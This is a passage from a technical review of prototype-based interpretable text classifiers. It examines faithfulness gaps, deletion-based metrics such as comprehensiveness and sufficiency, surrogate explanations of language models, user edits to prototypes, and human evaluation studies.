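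The sentence-level version of Proto-Trex and the model by Fanconi and colleagues also combine projection with non-negative weights, and the gap stays at zero because their encoders are frozen. ProtoryNet also projects its prototypes, but because it uses an LSTM, it has no class weights for ranking them.

Two newer designs, ProtoLens (Wei and Zhu) and PRISM (Ley and colleagues), still have the second fault because neither projects its prototypes onto training text. PRISM avoids the first fault by calculating exact contributions.

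### The opaque encoder

Even in a model without either fault, the explanation covers only the last steps of the computation. The encoder determines which texts are close together, and neither the contributions nor the displayed texts show how. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their remedy, as Xie and colleagues did for proto-lm.

The arithmetic can be exact and still leave out how the encoder classifies the text. In an extreme case, an encoder could separate the classes completely before any comparison with prototypes, by placing every positive review at (1, 0) and every negative one at (−1, 0). A prototype at each point would give perfect accuracy. Projection would move neither prototype, so the faithfulness gap would be zero, and the contributions would add up exactly. But the explanation for a positive review could show any positive review in the training data,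 because all of them have the same embedding.

Some trained models come close to this, such as Ni and colleagues' rerun of ProSeNet, which matched praise for customer service almost perfectly to a review about tacos. Something similar may partly explain why projection had so little effect on ProtoPatient. If fine-tuning gathers each class into a tight cluster, a prototype can move to any text in the cluster without changing many predictions. A small loss of accuracy from projection is therefore good news about the faithfulness gap, but it may also mean the displayed text is interchangeable with many others.

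The remedy also can't show whether two texts are close because of their topic, tone or length.

Koulogeorge and colleagues take what they call an axiomatic approach, checking whether an explanation meets conditions that any faithful explanation must meet. An explanation that fails a condition is unfaithful in that respect, but meeting the conditions does not prove that it is faithful overall. They argue that no existing metric can measure the faithfulness of whole training examples used as explanations. In November 2026, Sun still described measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

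### Comparison with image prototypes

Image prototypes have some of the same problems. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on models that compare parts of an input with prototypes. One known problem is that a model's similarity scores may differ from a person's judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a bird classifier gives similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that may not look alike to a person. The match between customer service and tacos is an example of the same problem in text.

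Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, marked the region of a bird photograph that best matched a prototype, then altered only pixels outside it. In one case, the prototype's highest similarity fell by 75 percent, so the match depended heavily on parts of the picture that the explanation left out. Highlighted words in text can mislead in the same way as a misplaced heat map when the encoder has mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. To reduce the problem in images, Sacha and colleagues also showed the network a copy of the picture with everything outside the region hidden, and penalised any change in the similarities. This made training about 40 percent slower. A similar penalty might work for text models that highlight words.

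*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) points out that heat maps also assume each position in the network's grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph, which the network's design doesn't guarantee. Text models mostly avoid this problem because their encoders usually produce one vector for each token, so it is clear which token a vector belongs to. Rectangular image patches also tend to include several objects or features.

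Text has no natural patch to cut out. Elhadri and colleagues consider it unclear how to define a prototype outside images, and only two of the 53 papers in their survey are about text. The faithfulness gap is mainly a problem for text models, because the image model ProtoPNet and many of its successors use projection. But experiments by Sacha and colleagues show that an image model can use projection and still highlight the wrong part of a picture. Koulogeorge and colleagues say they know of no unfaithful prototype networks for images, which may be true of the two faults they studied.

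## Tests that delete words or prototypes

The arithmetic of a prototype layer shows how much each prototype adds to a class score, but not which input words led the encoder to that result. In a deletion test, a researcher removes input words or a whole prototype used as evidence in the explanation, runs the model again and measures how much the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

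DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures. If P(x) is the probability of the predicted class for a text x, and r is the set of words named as evidence, then

- comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)
- sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

A model might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.40 after someone deletes "slow" and "rude", and 0.85 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a lower score means the words are more sufficient.

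To provide a baseline for the scores, DeYoung and colleagues also deleted random words. On film reviews, random deletion had a comprehensiveness of 0.058. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by fitting a simple model to altered copies of the text, scored 0.187. Attention weights agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked but scored only 0.129, so the words people find convincing are not always the ones that affect the model most.

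### Deleting words that people marked

Friedrich and colleagues ran two deletion tests on Proto-Trex. In the first, they used film reviews in which annotators had marked the evidence for each label, and either deleted the marked words or kept only those words. The SBERT version had a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and a sufficiency of −0.08. The negative sufficiency means that it was slightly more confident with only the marked words than with the full review. The GPT-2 version scored 0.12 and 0.02. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the models are generally faithful, because the evidence marked by annotators agrees with the evidence the models use.

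The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the deleted words came from the annotators, not from Proto-Trex's explanations. The scores would be the same whichever prototypes the model displayed. They show that the classifier responds to words people consider relevant, and an ordinary classification head on the same encoder might respond to them just as well.

More recent evidence suggests that agreement with people is a poor substitute for faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested three language models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the correlation between agreement and faithfulness was below 0.04 for every model. About 400 examples per model were enough to detect a strong correlation, but possibly not a weak one.

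### Removing the top prototype

In their second test, Friedrich and colleagues removed the prototype that contributed most to each prediction. Fanconi and colleagues later did the same with up to three prototypes, and repeated the test on versions of their model trained without one of its losses. All the results are accuracies on film reviews:

| Model | Prototypes | None removed | Top one | Top two | Top three |
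|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Trex, SBERT | 10 | 80.05% | 69.66% | – | – |
| Proto-Trex, GPT-2 | 10 | 84.57% | 49.91% | – | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues, all losses | 20 | 82.46% | 80.16% | 62.15% | 27.89% |
| Same, without clustering loss | 20 | 82.56% | 58.03% | 38.91% | 29.61% |
| Same, without distribution loss | 20 | 82.99% | 82.70% | 78.77% | 57.21% |

In a two-class task, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 84.57 to 49.91 percent, so at least 41 percent of its correct predictions must have changed. For SBERT, the minimum is 13 percent.

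Friedrich and colleagues take this as confirmation that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification. Removing a prototype's vector changes many predictions, so the vector matters. But the test doesn't use the displayed text, so it can't show whether that text describes the vector.

This matters most for the GPT-2 version, which has a faithfulness gap because it doesn't project its prototypes. The suppression experiment with PRISM has the same limitation, because it changed the vectors' influence but didn't test the training contexts shown for them.

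Removing a prototype also reveals little about its vector, because anyone can calculate the effect in advance. The prediction changes if the prototype accounts for more than the predicted class's lead.

A larger fall doesn't mean a more faithful explanation either. The three versions from Fanconi and colleagues are almost equally accurate and calculate their scores in the same way, so their reported contributions are equally exact. Yet removing the top prototype causes a fall of 24.5 points in one version and 0.3 in another. The test mainly measures redundancy, because other prototypes that support the same label can make up for the missing one.

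Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the model relies on many prototypes when trained without the clustering loss. Their figures are evidence against this, since removing just one prototype harms that version most.

### Deleting words that the model highlights

Fanconi and colleagues also tested the words their own model highlights, which is a better test of its explanations. They used the words that most affected the input's similarity to the three prototypes that contributed most. For comparison, they trained a rationale-based network, a 2016 design that selects words from the text and then classifies the text using only those words.

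| Model | Comprehensiveness (points) | Sufficiency (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with BERT | 52.90 | 2.63 | 82.65% |
| Rationale-based network | 19.12 | 5.81 | 73.84% |

Deleting the highlighted words lowers the predicted class's probability by more than 50 percentage points, and keeping only those words hardly changes it. This is good evidence that the prototype model depends on the words it highlights. However, the test favours this highlighting method because the method also chooses which words to highlight by deleting them.

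The comparison with the other network is much weaker, because the two models differ in their encoders and accuracy as well as in how they explain themselves. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why this matters with two simple models that each add up four features:

- Model 1: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- Model 2: 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features are present, both models output 1. The correct explanation of each model is its list of weights. Removing the features in order of importance lowers model 1's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. For model 2, the average is 0.90. Both explanations are fully correct, but model 2 gets a better comprehensiveness score because it relies on fewer features.

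The highest possible score varies even more between real classifiers. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that it averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score using the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text, which would give both simple models a perfect 1. Without such rescaling, we can't tell from a 33.8-point lead in comprehensiveness which of Fanconi and colleagues' two models has the more faithful explanations.

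Rationale-based networks are also awkward baselines. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as inherently faithful because the part that classifies the text receives only the selected words. Comprehensiveness can still be low if the model selects other useful words once the first ones are deleted. Fanconi and colleagues point out that the selecting part may make the decision itself and pass on words that merely signal the answer.

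### ProtoSurE: imitating a language model

The tests so far examine classifiers that contain prototypes. ProtoSurE instead explains a separate language model by imitating it. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, train this surrogate as follows:

1. Ask the language model to classify a set of texts, and store its answers. The correct labels aren't needed.
2. Split each text into sentences and encode them. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each word affected the language model's answer, help to determine how much weight each word gets.
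3. Compare every sentence with every prototype by cosine similarity.
4. Multiply the similarities by class weights and add up the results over all sentences.
5. Adjust the surrogate so that its label matches the language model's. Two more losses pull each prototype towards its nearest training sentence and discourage overlap between prototypes.

In one example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. The prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence contributes 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02. The user sees the training sentence nearest to each prototype, but ProtoSurE doesn't project the prototypes onto those sentences.

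Wei and colleagues used ProtoSurE to imitate four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries and consumer complaints. ProtoSurE's label matched the language model's for 89.6 percent of texts on average. *Learning to Explain*, the preprint of the same work, reports match rates from 70.2 percent for Llama 3.2 on encyclopedia entries to 98.7 percent for Mistral on hotel reviews.

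Fidelity is the first of seven metrics. The other six test whether ProtoSurE identifies the sentences that matter. Wei and colleagues compared it with four methods that score individual words: SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and DeepLIFT. The table gives averages for three of the four language models:

| Metric | Better | ProtoSurE | Best of the four baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.175 | 0.138 |
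| Sufficiency | Lower | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| Share of sentences removed, in order of importance, before the label changes | Lower | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Share of texts whose label changes without the top sentence | Higher | 0.165 | 0.132 |
| Correlation between a sentence's importance and the effect of deleting it | Higher | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Correlation between adding sentences in order and the rise in probability | Higher | 0.335 | 0.327 |

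(The published average for ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness is 0.192, but the individual results average 0.175.)

ProtoSurE scores best on every metric, though often by a small margin. Its absolute scores are also modest. Deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranks first leaves the label unchanged in about five out of six texts, and the correlation of 0.100 means that its ranking is only weakly related to the effect of deleting each sentence.

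The comparison probably favours ProtoSurE because the baselines score words, and Wei and colleagues averaged those scores to rank sentences. For example, a nine-word sentence with one word scoring 0.9 and the rest scoring 0 averages 0.1, so it ranks below a three-word sentence whose words each score 0.2. A stronger baseline would delete one whole sentence at a time and measure the effect on the language model.

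It is also unclear which model's probabilities the metrics use, because the formulas in *Learning to Explain* refer only to "the model". The scores are informative about the language model only if it produced the probabilities.

A test on GPT-4o-mini is less convincing. For hotel reviews, ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness was 0.005, compared with 0.004 when GPT-4o-mini explained its own answers, so deleting the sentences that either method picked made little difference. For ProtoSurE, the correlation between a sentence's importance and the effect of deleting it was −0.239, which means that sentences it ranked higher tended to matter less. The correlation was negative for the other methods too.

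### What matching outputs prove

A surrogate that matches a language model's labels is useful for predicting them, but it may reach them differently. The two simple models from Edin and colleagues both output 1 when every feature is present. If x₃ is missing, model 1 outputs 0.9 and model 2 outputs 0.3, a difference that tests on complete inputs alone would not reveal.

A similar difference could go unnoticed in hotel reviews. Guests who praise the room often praise the staff too, so if a language model relied on comments about staff and its surrogate relied on comments about rooms, the two would usually assign the same labels. The surrogate would still give the wrong explanation for the model's labels.

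On easy tasks, two classifiers can also agree often without one imitating the other. If each gets 95 percent of two-class examples right and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 percent of the examples. The overall fidelity therefore doesn't show how much ProtoSurE learned about the language model beyond the correct answers. Agreement on the texts the language model gets wrong would be more informative.

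Wei and colleagues trained a version of ProtoSurE without the attribution scores, its direct information about which words the language model used. For Llama 3.1, average fidelity fell only from 91.9 to 91.1 percent, so most of the agreement evidently doesn't require that information.

*Learning to Explain* correctly warns that the explanations are only as faithful as the surrogate's approximation of the language model. Even perfect agreement on ordinary reviews would not show that the two models reach their labels in the same way. Researchers could learn more by editing reviews to say that the room is excellent and the staff are rude, then checking whether the models still agree on the label. The deletion metrics go some way towards this because they test the chosen sentences as well as the final label.

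### The problem of unnatural text

Deletion tests are based on the assumption that removing relevant words should change the prediction and removing irrelevant ones should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption has attracted justified criticism, and they don't necessarily endorse it. Deleting "rude" and "slow" from "the staff were rude and the food was slow" leaves "the staff were and the food was". A classifier trained on normal reviews may give an odd prediction for that fragment because it is unlike the training data, so a fall in probability may have little to do with the importance of the missing words.

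*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a wrapper designed to exploit this weakness. It detects texts with missing words and changes the model's output only for those texts.

This 2023 paper reports that, on a set of medical articles, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while accuracy on normal texts stayed the same. Comprehensiveness rose even for randomly chosen words, from 0.05 to 0.65.

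One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on texts with deletions, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists this approach and another that fills the gaps with plausible content. But retraining produces a different model, and Basu and Chakraborty argue that people who audit a system usually want to know about the version in use.

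A simpler option is to replace the words with a marker. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "[REDACTED]" to preserve the sentence's grammar. The edited text is still unusual, since most reviews don't contain redactions.

A third option is to delete words randomly, using each word's importance score as its probability of staying in the text. This avoids a strict cutoff between important words and the rest. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this method. If one explanation gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 3.2 words remain. If another gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of only 1.6 remain. The first explanation may appear more sufficient just because it keeps more of the text.

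Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of an explanation's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same average number of words. In this example, a power of about 4.4 would reduce the first explanation's average to 1.6 words as well.

### A better-controlled test

Basu and Chakraborty compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size. The random sets also produce unnatural text, so any advantage of the highlighted words is less likely to come from the deletion itself. Their test has four steps:

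1. Keep the 20 percent of words that the explanation ranks highest, and remove the rest.
2. Measure how much of the original prediction remains.
3. Repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words.
4. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the highlighted words beat.

They run the test twice, once deleting the other words and once replacing them with words from other texts. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. When only "gorgeous seductive" is kept, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79 percent of the effect. The two words do better than 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent. When words from other texts replace the deleted words, the win rate falls to 68 percent.

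Deleting words and replacing them can lead to opposite conclusions about an explanation. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion but 42.6 percent with replacement, which is worse than choosing words at random. Across seven language models and four tasks, switching methods moved 5 of 28 attention results across the threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting both results and treating a large difference between them as a sign of uncertainty.

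Comparing explanations with random sets also reveals misleading raw scores. In a separate experiment on language models' written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared their test with the raw scores from *ERASER*. The results differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. One explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but scored higher than only 19 percent of the random sets.

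A similar test would suit prototype classifiers. Researchers could highlight the same number of words for a prototype model and for an ordinary classification head on the same encoder, then compare each set of highlighted words with random sets under both deletion and replacement. They could test a prototype's importance by comparing the effect of removing the top prototype with that of removing a random one that supports the same class. They could test the displayed text by counting how many predictions change after projection.

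## Editing prototypes to change a classifier

Researchers delete a prototype to measure its influence, but a user might delete or rewrite one because it is confusing or reflects a mistake in the training data. Such edits to text classifiers have mostly made the prototypes easier to read, with little change in accuracy. It is much less clear whether they changed the classifiers' decisions.

### How ProSeNet handles an edit

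Ming and colleagues let users create, revise or delete prototypes in ProSeNet, their recurrent model for sequences. An edit has three steps:

1. The user chooses a text for a new or existing prototype, or deletes a prototype.
2. The encoder turns the chosen text into an embedding, which becomes the prototype's vector.
3. The whole model trains a little longer. As the encoder changes, the model recomputes the prototype's vector from the same text.

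Suppose the encoder first places the new prototype "the waiter ignored us" at (1.0, 2.0), and further training moves that text to (1.2, 1.7). The prototype moves with it, so its faithfulness gap stays at zero. In ordinary training, projection could have attached the prototype to a different review.

When a user adds a prototype, they choose its text, but fine-tuning sets its class weight. ProSeNet's L1 penalty pushes this weight towards zero, so the prototype could end up with almost no influence on predictions.

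### The Mechanical Turk study

Ming and colleagues tested their edits in two rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each of the study's 70 questions showed a text and three prototypes, and participants chose the prototype most similar to the text or "none of the above". The researchers treated the answer with the most votes as correct and measured how often the model agreed with it.

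After the first round, 13 prototypes were replaced and 5 were removed. In the second round, the model's agreement with people rose from 61.8 to 68.2 percent, while its accuracy on test data hardly changed.

A rise of 6.4 points is four or five questions out of 70. If we treat each round as an independent sample of 70 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

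The study also provides little evidence of what ordinary users could achieve, because the researchers made the edits themselves, guided by the first round's answers. They dropped respondents with less than 50 percent accuracy. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click at random, but if "accuracy" meant agreement with the most popular answer, it also excluded people who judged similarity differently from the majority.

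Agreement in this study is about which texts seem similar, not which label is right, so it could rise without any change in the model's labels. For example, a clearer prototype could replace a confusing one with the same class weight, which would still improve the explanation. A useful control would be to replace 13 randomly chosen prototypes and fine-tune the model in the same way.

### ProtoSteer: an editing tool for experts

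*ProtoSteer* lets domain experts edit ProSeNet without help from its developers. Its interface lists each prototype with its class weights and a bar showing how many of the nearest examples the model classifies correctly. Users can sort the list to find near-duplicates or prototypes associated with many errors.

To create a prototype, an expert can search the training data for sequences similar to a query. One type of search finds the longest series of events that appears in the same order in both the query and a training sequence, then divides its length by the length of the query. If a mechanic searches for fault codes A, B, C, D and a vehicle's log contains A, C, D in that order, the log scores 3/4. After fine-tuning, the tool shows how the examples nearest to each prototype have changed.

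In the case studies, the experts' revisions made the prototypes more concise and the model more interpretable, while accuracy remained similar. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the retraining after such edits as "for performance gain", but the reported benefit was readability.

### iProto-Trex: edits for confident and unsure users

Friedrich and colleagues created iProto-Trex, an interactive version of Proto-Trex. It offers different edits for users who know what they want and users who only know what they dislike.

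Confident users can **remove**, **add** or **replace** a prototype, and the final layer is then retrained for the new set. Unsure users can keep the prototypes they like and have the model relearn the others, either from scratch (**re-initialise**) or from their current positions (**fine-tune**). They can also **prune** a prototype to shorten it, as long as its cosine similarity to the original stays above a threshold, initially 0.8.

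Pruning cuts off the text after two sentences or 15 tokens. One pruned prototype, which ends "didn't get our entree for", is shorter but not much clearer.

**Soft replacement** lets a user suggest a text and choose a certainty value c between 0 and 1. The training objective pulls the old prototype towards the suggestion until their similarity reaches c. A loss that does this is

−λ · min(sim(p_old, p_new), c),

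where λ sets the strength of the pull. (The published formula uses a maximum and no minus sign, so minimising it would push the two apart.) If the similarity is already 0.6, a certainty of 0.5 has no effect, while a certainty of 0.9 pulls the prototype closer.

Friedrich and colleagues tried all of these edits on one negative prototype in a Yelp model:

| Edit | Balanced accuracy | Prototype afterwards (shortened) |
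|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64% | "Horrible customer service and service does not care about safety features" |
| Retrain the final layer only | 93.64% | Unchanged |
| Prune | 93.64% | The beginning of the same text |
| Remove | 93.61% | – |
| Add | 93.79% | The original, plus "They offer a bad service." |
| Replace | 93.78% | "They offer a bad service." |
| Re-initialise | 93.80% | "Terrible delivery service." |
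| Fine-tune | 93.81% | "Terrible delivery service." |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.5 | 93.81% | "Terrible delivery service." |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.9 | 93.79% | "I really don't recommend this place." |
| Soft replacement, c = 1.0 | 93.79% | "They offer a bad service." |

Accuracy stayed between 93.64 and 93.81 percent for every edit except removal. The user's text is much easier to read than the original and did not reduce accuracy, which is useful for anyone who wants clearer explanations.

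These scores do not show that human knowledge improved the classifier. The highest ones came from edits in which the user's suggestion played no part, including soft replacement with c = 0.5, which led to the same text as fine-tuning. The scores also span only 0.2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of ±0.16 points that Friedrich and colleagues report for the unedited model. The user was also hypothetical, since the researchers chose the replacement text themselves.

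### What unchanged accuracy can hide

Removing the prototype from the Yelp model lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, even though Friedrich and colleagues had chosen it for its high contribution. The retrained final layer could evidently use other prototypes instead. If a model doesn't need a prototype, replacing the prototype's text is unlikely to affect accuracy either.

The contributions to one prediction show this kind of shift. The review says that staff are "available to assist, but limited to the knowledge and understanding of the individual", and the model labels it negative. Here the edit replaced a different prototype:

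| Prototype (shortened) | Class weight before | Contribution before | Class weight after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They literally treat you like you are bothering them" | 6.95 | 4.01 | Replaced | – |
| "They offer a bad service." | – | – | 3.25 | 1.63 |
| "They sat us 30 minutes late" | 2.61 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 1.58 |
| "This place is horrible" | 2.02 | 0.73 | 3.01 | 1.08 |

The new prototype has less than half the class weight of the old one, and the weights of the other two rose by about 60 and 50 percent. The edit therefore changed both the displayed text and how the model calculated the score, but the explanation still supports the same label.

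As with projection, corrected labels and new mistakes can cancel out in the accuracy figure. In a two-class task, a rise in accuracy from 93.64 to 93.81 percent means that between 0.17 and 12.55 percent of the predicted labels changed. The maximum (6.36 + 6.19) would occur if the edited model corrected all the old mistakes and made entirely new ones. For 30,000 test reviews, the range is 51 to 3,765 changed labels, treating balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy.

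Researchers could settle this without a new experiment by reporting how many labels changed. They should compare that number with how many labels change when the unedited model is retrained, because retraining alone can alter some predictions.

### Removing a planted bias

A stronger test of steering is whether an edit fixes a known fault. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with bird photographs in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, using a different colour for each, and the model learned prototypes that recognised the squares. They asked 31 people without specialist training to find and remove those prototypes.

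Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed but considers many sets of class weights that work almost equally well. Near the best weights w*, it approximates the loss as

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. Removing a prototype fixes its weight at zero, and the other weights can change to compensate.

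Suppose two similar prototypes each have a best weight of 1, and changing their weights by a and b raises the loss by (a + b)² + 0.1(a − b)². Removing the first prototype makes a = −1. The loss then rises by 1.1 if the second weight stays at 1, but by only 0.36 if it increases to 1.82. In one real case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two looked fairly different.

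Participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. Removing them with Proto-RSet lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while setting their weights to zero lowered it by 6.4 points. Retraining the final layer with a penalty on those weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. But in separate tests, this kind of retraining left some weight on the prototypes it was meant to remove, so developers should check that an edit has taken effect.

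This is good evidence that people without training in machine learning can find a planted fault and remove the prototypes responsible. The accuracy figures don't directly show that the bias disappeared, because other prototypes might still respond to the squares. A more direct test would put one species' square on photographs of another species and count how often the model predicts the species associated with the square, before and after the edit.

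Donnelly and colleagues also found an edit that clearly changed a model's decisions. They wanted to remove 10 of the 21 prototypes in a skin lesion model because those 10 ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as essential, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. The model evidently depended on a prototype that looked irrelevant to people. Removing a real bias may therefore lower accuracy on ordinary test data, especially if the bias helps the model there.

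Some newer designs let people correct a single prediction as well as the model. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes an image model that lets users reject a match to a prototype or assign the whole match to a different one. Users can also correct the human-readable concepts attached to a prototype, such as a colour or shape. This can affect every image that matches the prototype, whereas rejecting a match affects only one image.

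### Targeted edits to time series and text models

For medical time series, *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration* links each prototype to a real training series so that experts can understand the model and improve it. The closest recent test of a targeted edit is on forecasting rather than classification. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, predict electricity demand by mixing typical curves. Each prototype has a vector for matching the input and a curve for making the forecast:

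forecast = Σᵢ (share of prototype i) × (curve of prototype i),

where the shares sum to one. If a day matches a workday curve with a share of 0.8 and a holiday curve with a share of 0.2, and the curves predict demand of 100 and 60 at noon, the forecast is 80 + 12 = 92.

The prototypes form a tree. The model splits a broad holiday prototype into one for the Spring Festival (Chinese New Year) and one for other holidays. Peng and colleagues knew that demand changes during the festival, so they manually split its prototype in two. After further training, one new prototype covered the whole festival period. The other became stronger from New Year's Day onwards and showed lower demand during the day and a higher evening peak.

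The average squared error for Spring Festival predictions fell about 9 percent, from 0.099 to 0.090, over five training runs. This is better evidence of steering than overall accuracy, because Peng and colleagues measured the effect where they expected it.

However, the split also gave the model an extra curve for those days, which might have helped even without expert knowledge. ProtoTS has an automatic rule that splits the prototypes with the largest errors, so comparing the expert's split with the rule's choice would be a fair control. It would also be useful to know whether forecasts for other days changed.

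For text, the clearest changes in behaviour are in PRISM, a generative model. Suppressing prototypes reduced sexual content, and learned controllers improved answers to questions. The text classifiers have not yet been tested as directly.

Researchers could test prototype editing by planting a bias in a sentiment classifier. They could train it on reviews in which most mentions of Las Vegas are negative, then ask users to find and edit the prototypes responsible. The test set would contain pairs of reviews that are identical except that one says "Las Vegas" and the other says "Chicago". If the classifier labels the two reviews differently in 200 of 1,000 pairs before the edit and 40 afterwards, the edit has removed most of the measured bias. Editing random prototypes should have much less effect, and labels for unrelated reviews should mostly stay the same.

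The encoder might limit how well editing prototypes works. If it places every review that mentions Las Vegas near complaints, those reviews will still be close to other complaint prototypes after a user deletes the one about Las Vegas. ProSeNet's fine-tuning can change the encoder, but it is unlikely to remove this bias if the training reviews still contain it. Proto-Trex keeps its encoder frozen, so users can only change which prototypes the model compares with the input and how much each one counts.

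## Studies of human readers

Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness without human readers, but they need readers to find out whether prototypes help people. Studies have given people five kinds of task: matching a prototype to an input, finding the prototype responsible for a mistake, predicting the model's output, doing the model's task themselves, and rating the explanation. A person can match prototypes to reviews correctly and still be unable to predict how the model will label the next review, so the results for each kind of task need to be considered separately.

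### Matching a prototype to a text

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people about ProtoryNet, their sentence-level model. Sixty-nine were technical users from the researchers' university, with advanced knowledge of recurrent networks. The other 42 were non-technical workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Each question showed a text from Yelp and offered four options: the prototype that the model had matched to it, two random prototypes, and "None of the above". Ten questions were about ProtoryNet and ten about ProSeNet, which matches whole reviews. Participants with and without technical knowledge both agreed with the model significantly more often for ProtoryNet, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

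The result supports the idea that short prototypes are easier to recognise, but the random alternatives make the task fairly easy. Suppose the survey used the Yelp model with 15 prototypes, five of which are strongly positive. When one of those five is the right answer, there is about a 49 percent chance that neither random alternative is strongly positive. A reader could then identify the right answer from tone alone. Using the second- and third-nearest prototypes as alternatives would make the test harder.

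Good matching is evidence of plausibility because matching compares the displayed text with people's own sense of similarity. It doesn't involve the class scores. If a developer rewrote the displayed prototypes to resemble the reviews more closely, matching would improve, even though the new texts might describe the vectors less accurately. The same limitation applies to the two-round study of ProSeNet, in which agreement with people rose after the researchers edited its prototypes.

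### Finding the cause of a mistake

Hong and colleagues also tested whether people could diagnose errors. They assigned each participant to one of the two models, explained how it worked, showed three reviews it had misclassified, and asked which prototype was responsible. Technical users did significantly better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not significant for non-technical users.

One of the reviews complains about a car repair that cost $800 and made the car worse. ProtoryNet wrongly labelled it positive after matching its three sentences to these prototypes:

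- "Definitely won't be going back to this location", with a sentiment score of 0.005
- a remark about a business receiving many complaint letters, with a score of 0.198
- "but eh", with a score of 0.683

The third is the obvious answer, but a participant could find it by looking for the only score above 0.5, without reading the prototypes.

The ProSeNet version of the question is much harder, and length is only part of the reason. It shows three long reviews, with these numbers:

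| Prototype | Similarity | Class and weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a shop that is open 24 hours | 0.732 | Positive, 0.784 | 0.57 |
| A tiny Starbucks with friendly staff | 0.718 | Negative, 0.445 | 0.32 |
| Fried chicken that exceeded expectations | 0.715 | Negative, 0.751 | 0.54 |

Hong and colleagues had taught participants to multiply and add these numbers. Here the result favours "negative" by 0.28, but the model predicted "positive". Prototypes missing from the display must therefore have contributed to the mistake, and participants could not identify them from the question.

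Neither version tests what caused the error. Hong and colleagues chose the correct answers by discussion, and later found that most participants agreed with them. But ProtoryNet's LSTM can combine prototypes in ways that their individual scores don't show. Replacing "but eh" with a negative prototype and running the LSTM again would have tested whether "but eh" caused the error.

### Predicting the model's output

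Hase and Bansal tested more carefully whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different dataset and method, giving 39 tests and 2,166 responses in total. One classifier classified film-review excerpts by sentiment, and the other predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

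In each test, students used one of five kinds of explanation: prototypes; LIME, which scores individual words or facts; Anchor, which finds conditions that make the prediction very likely; a method that edits the input step by step until the prediction changes; or a combination of all four.

The forward test had four stages:

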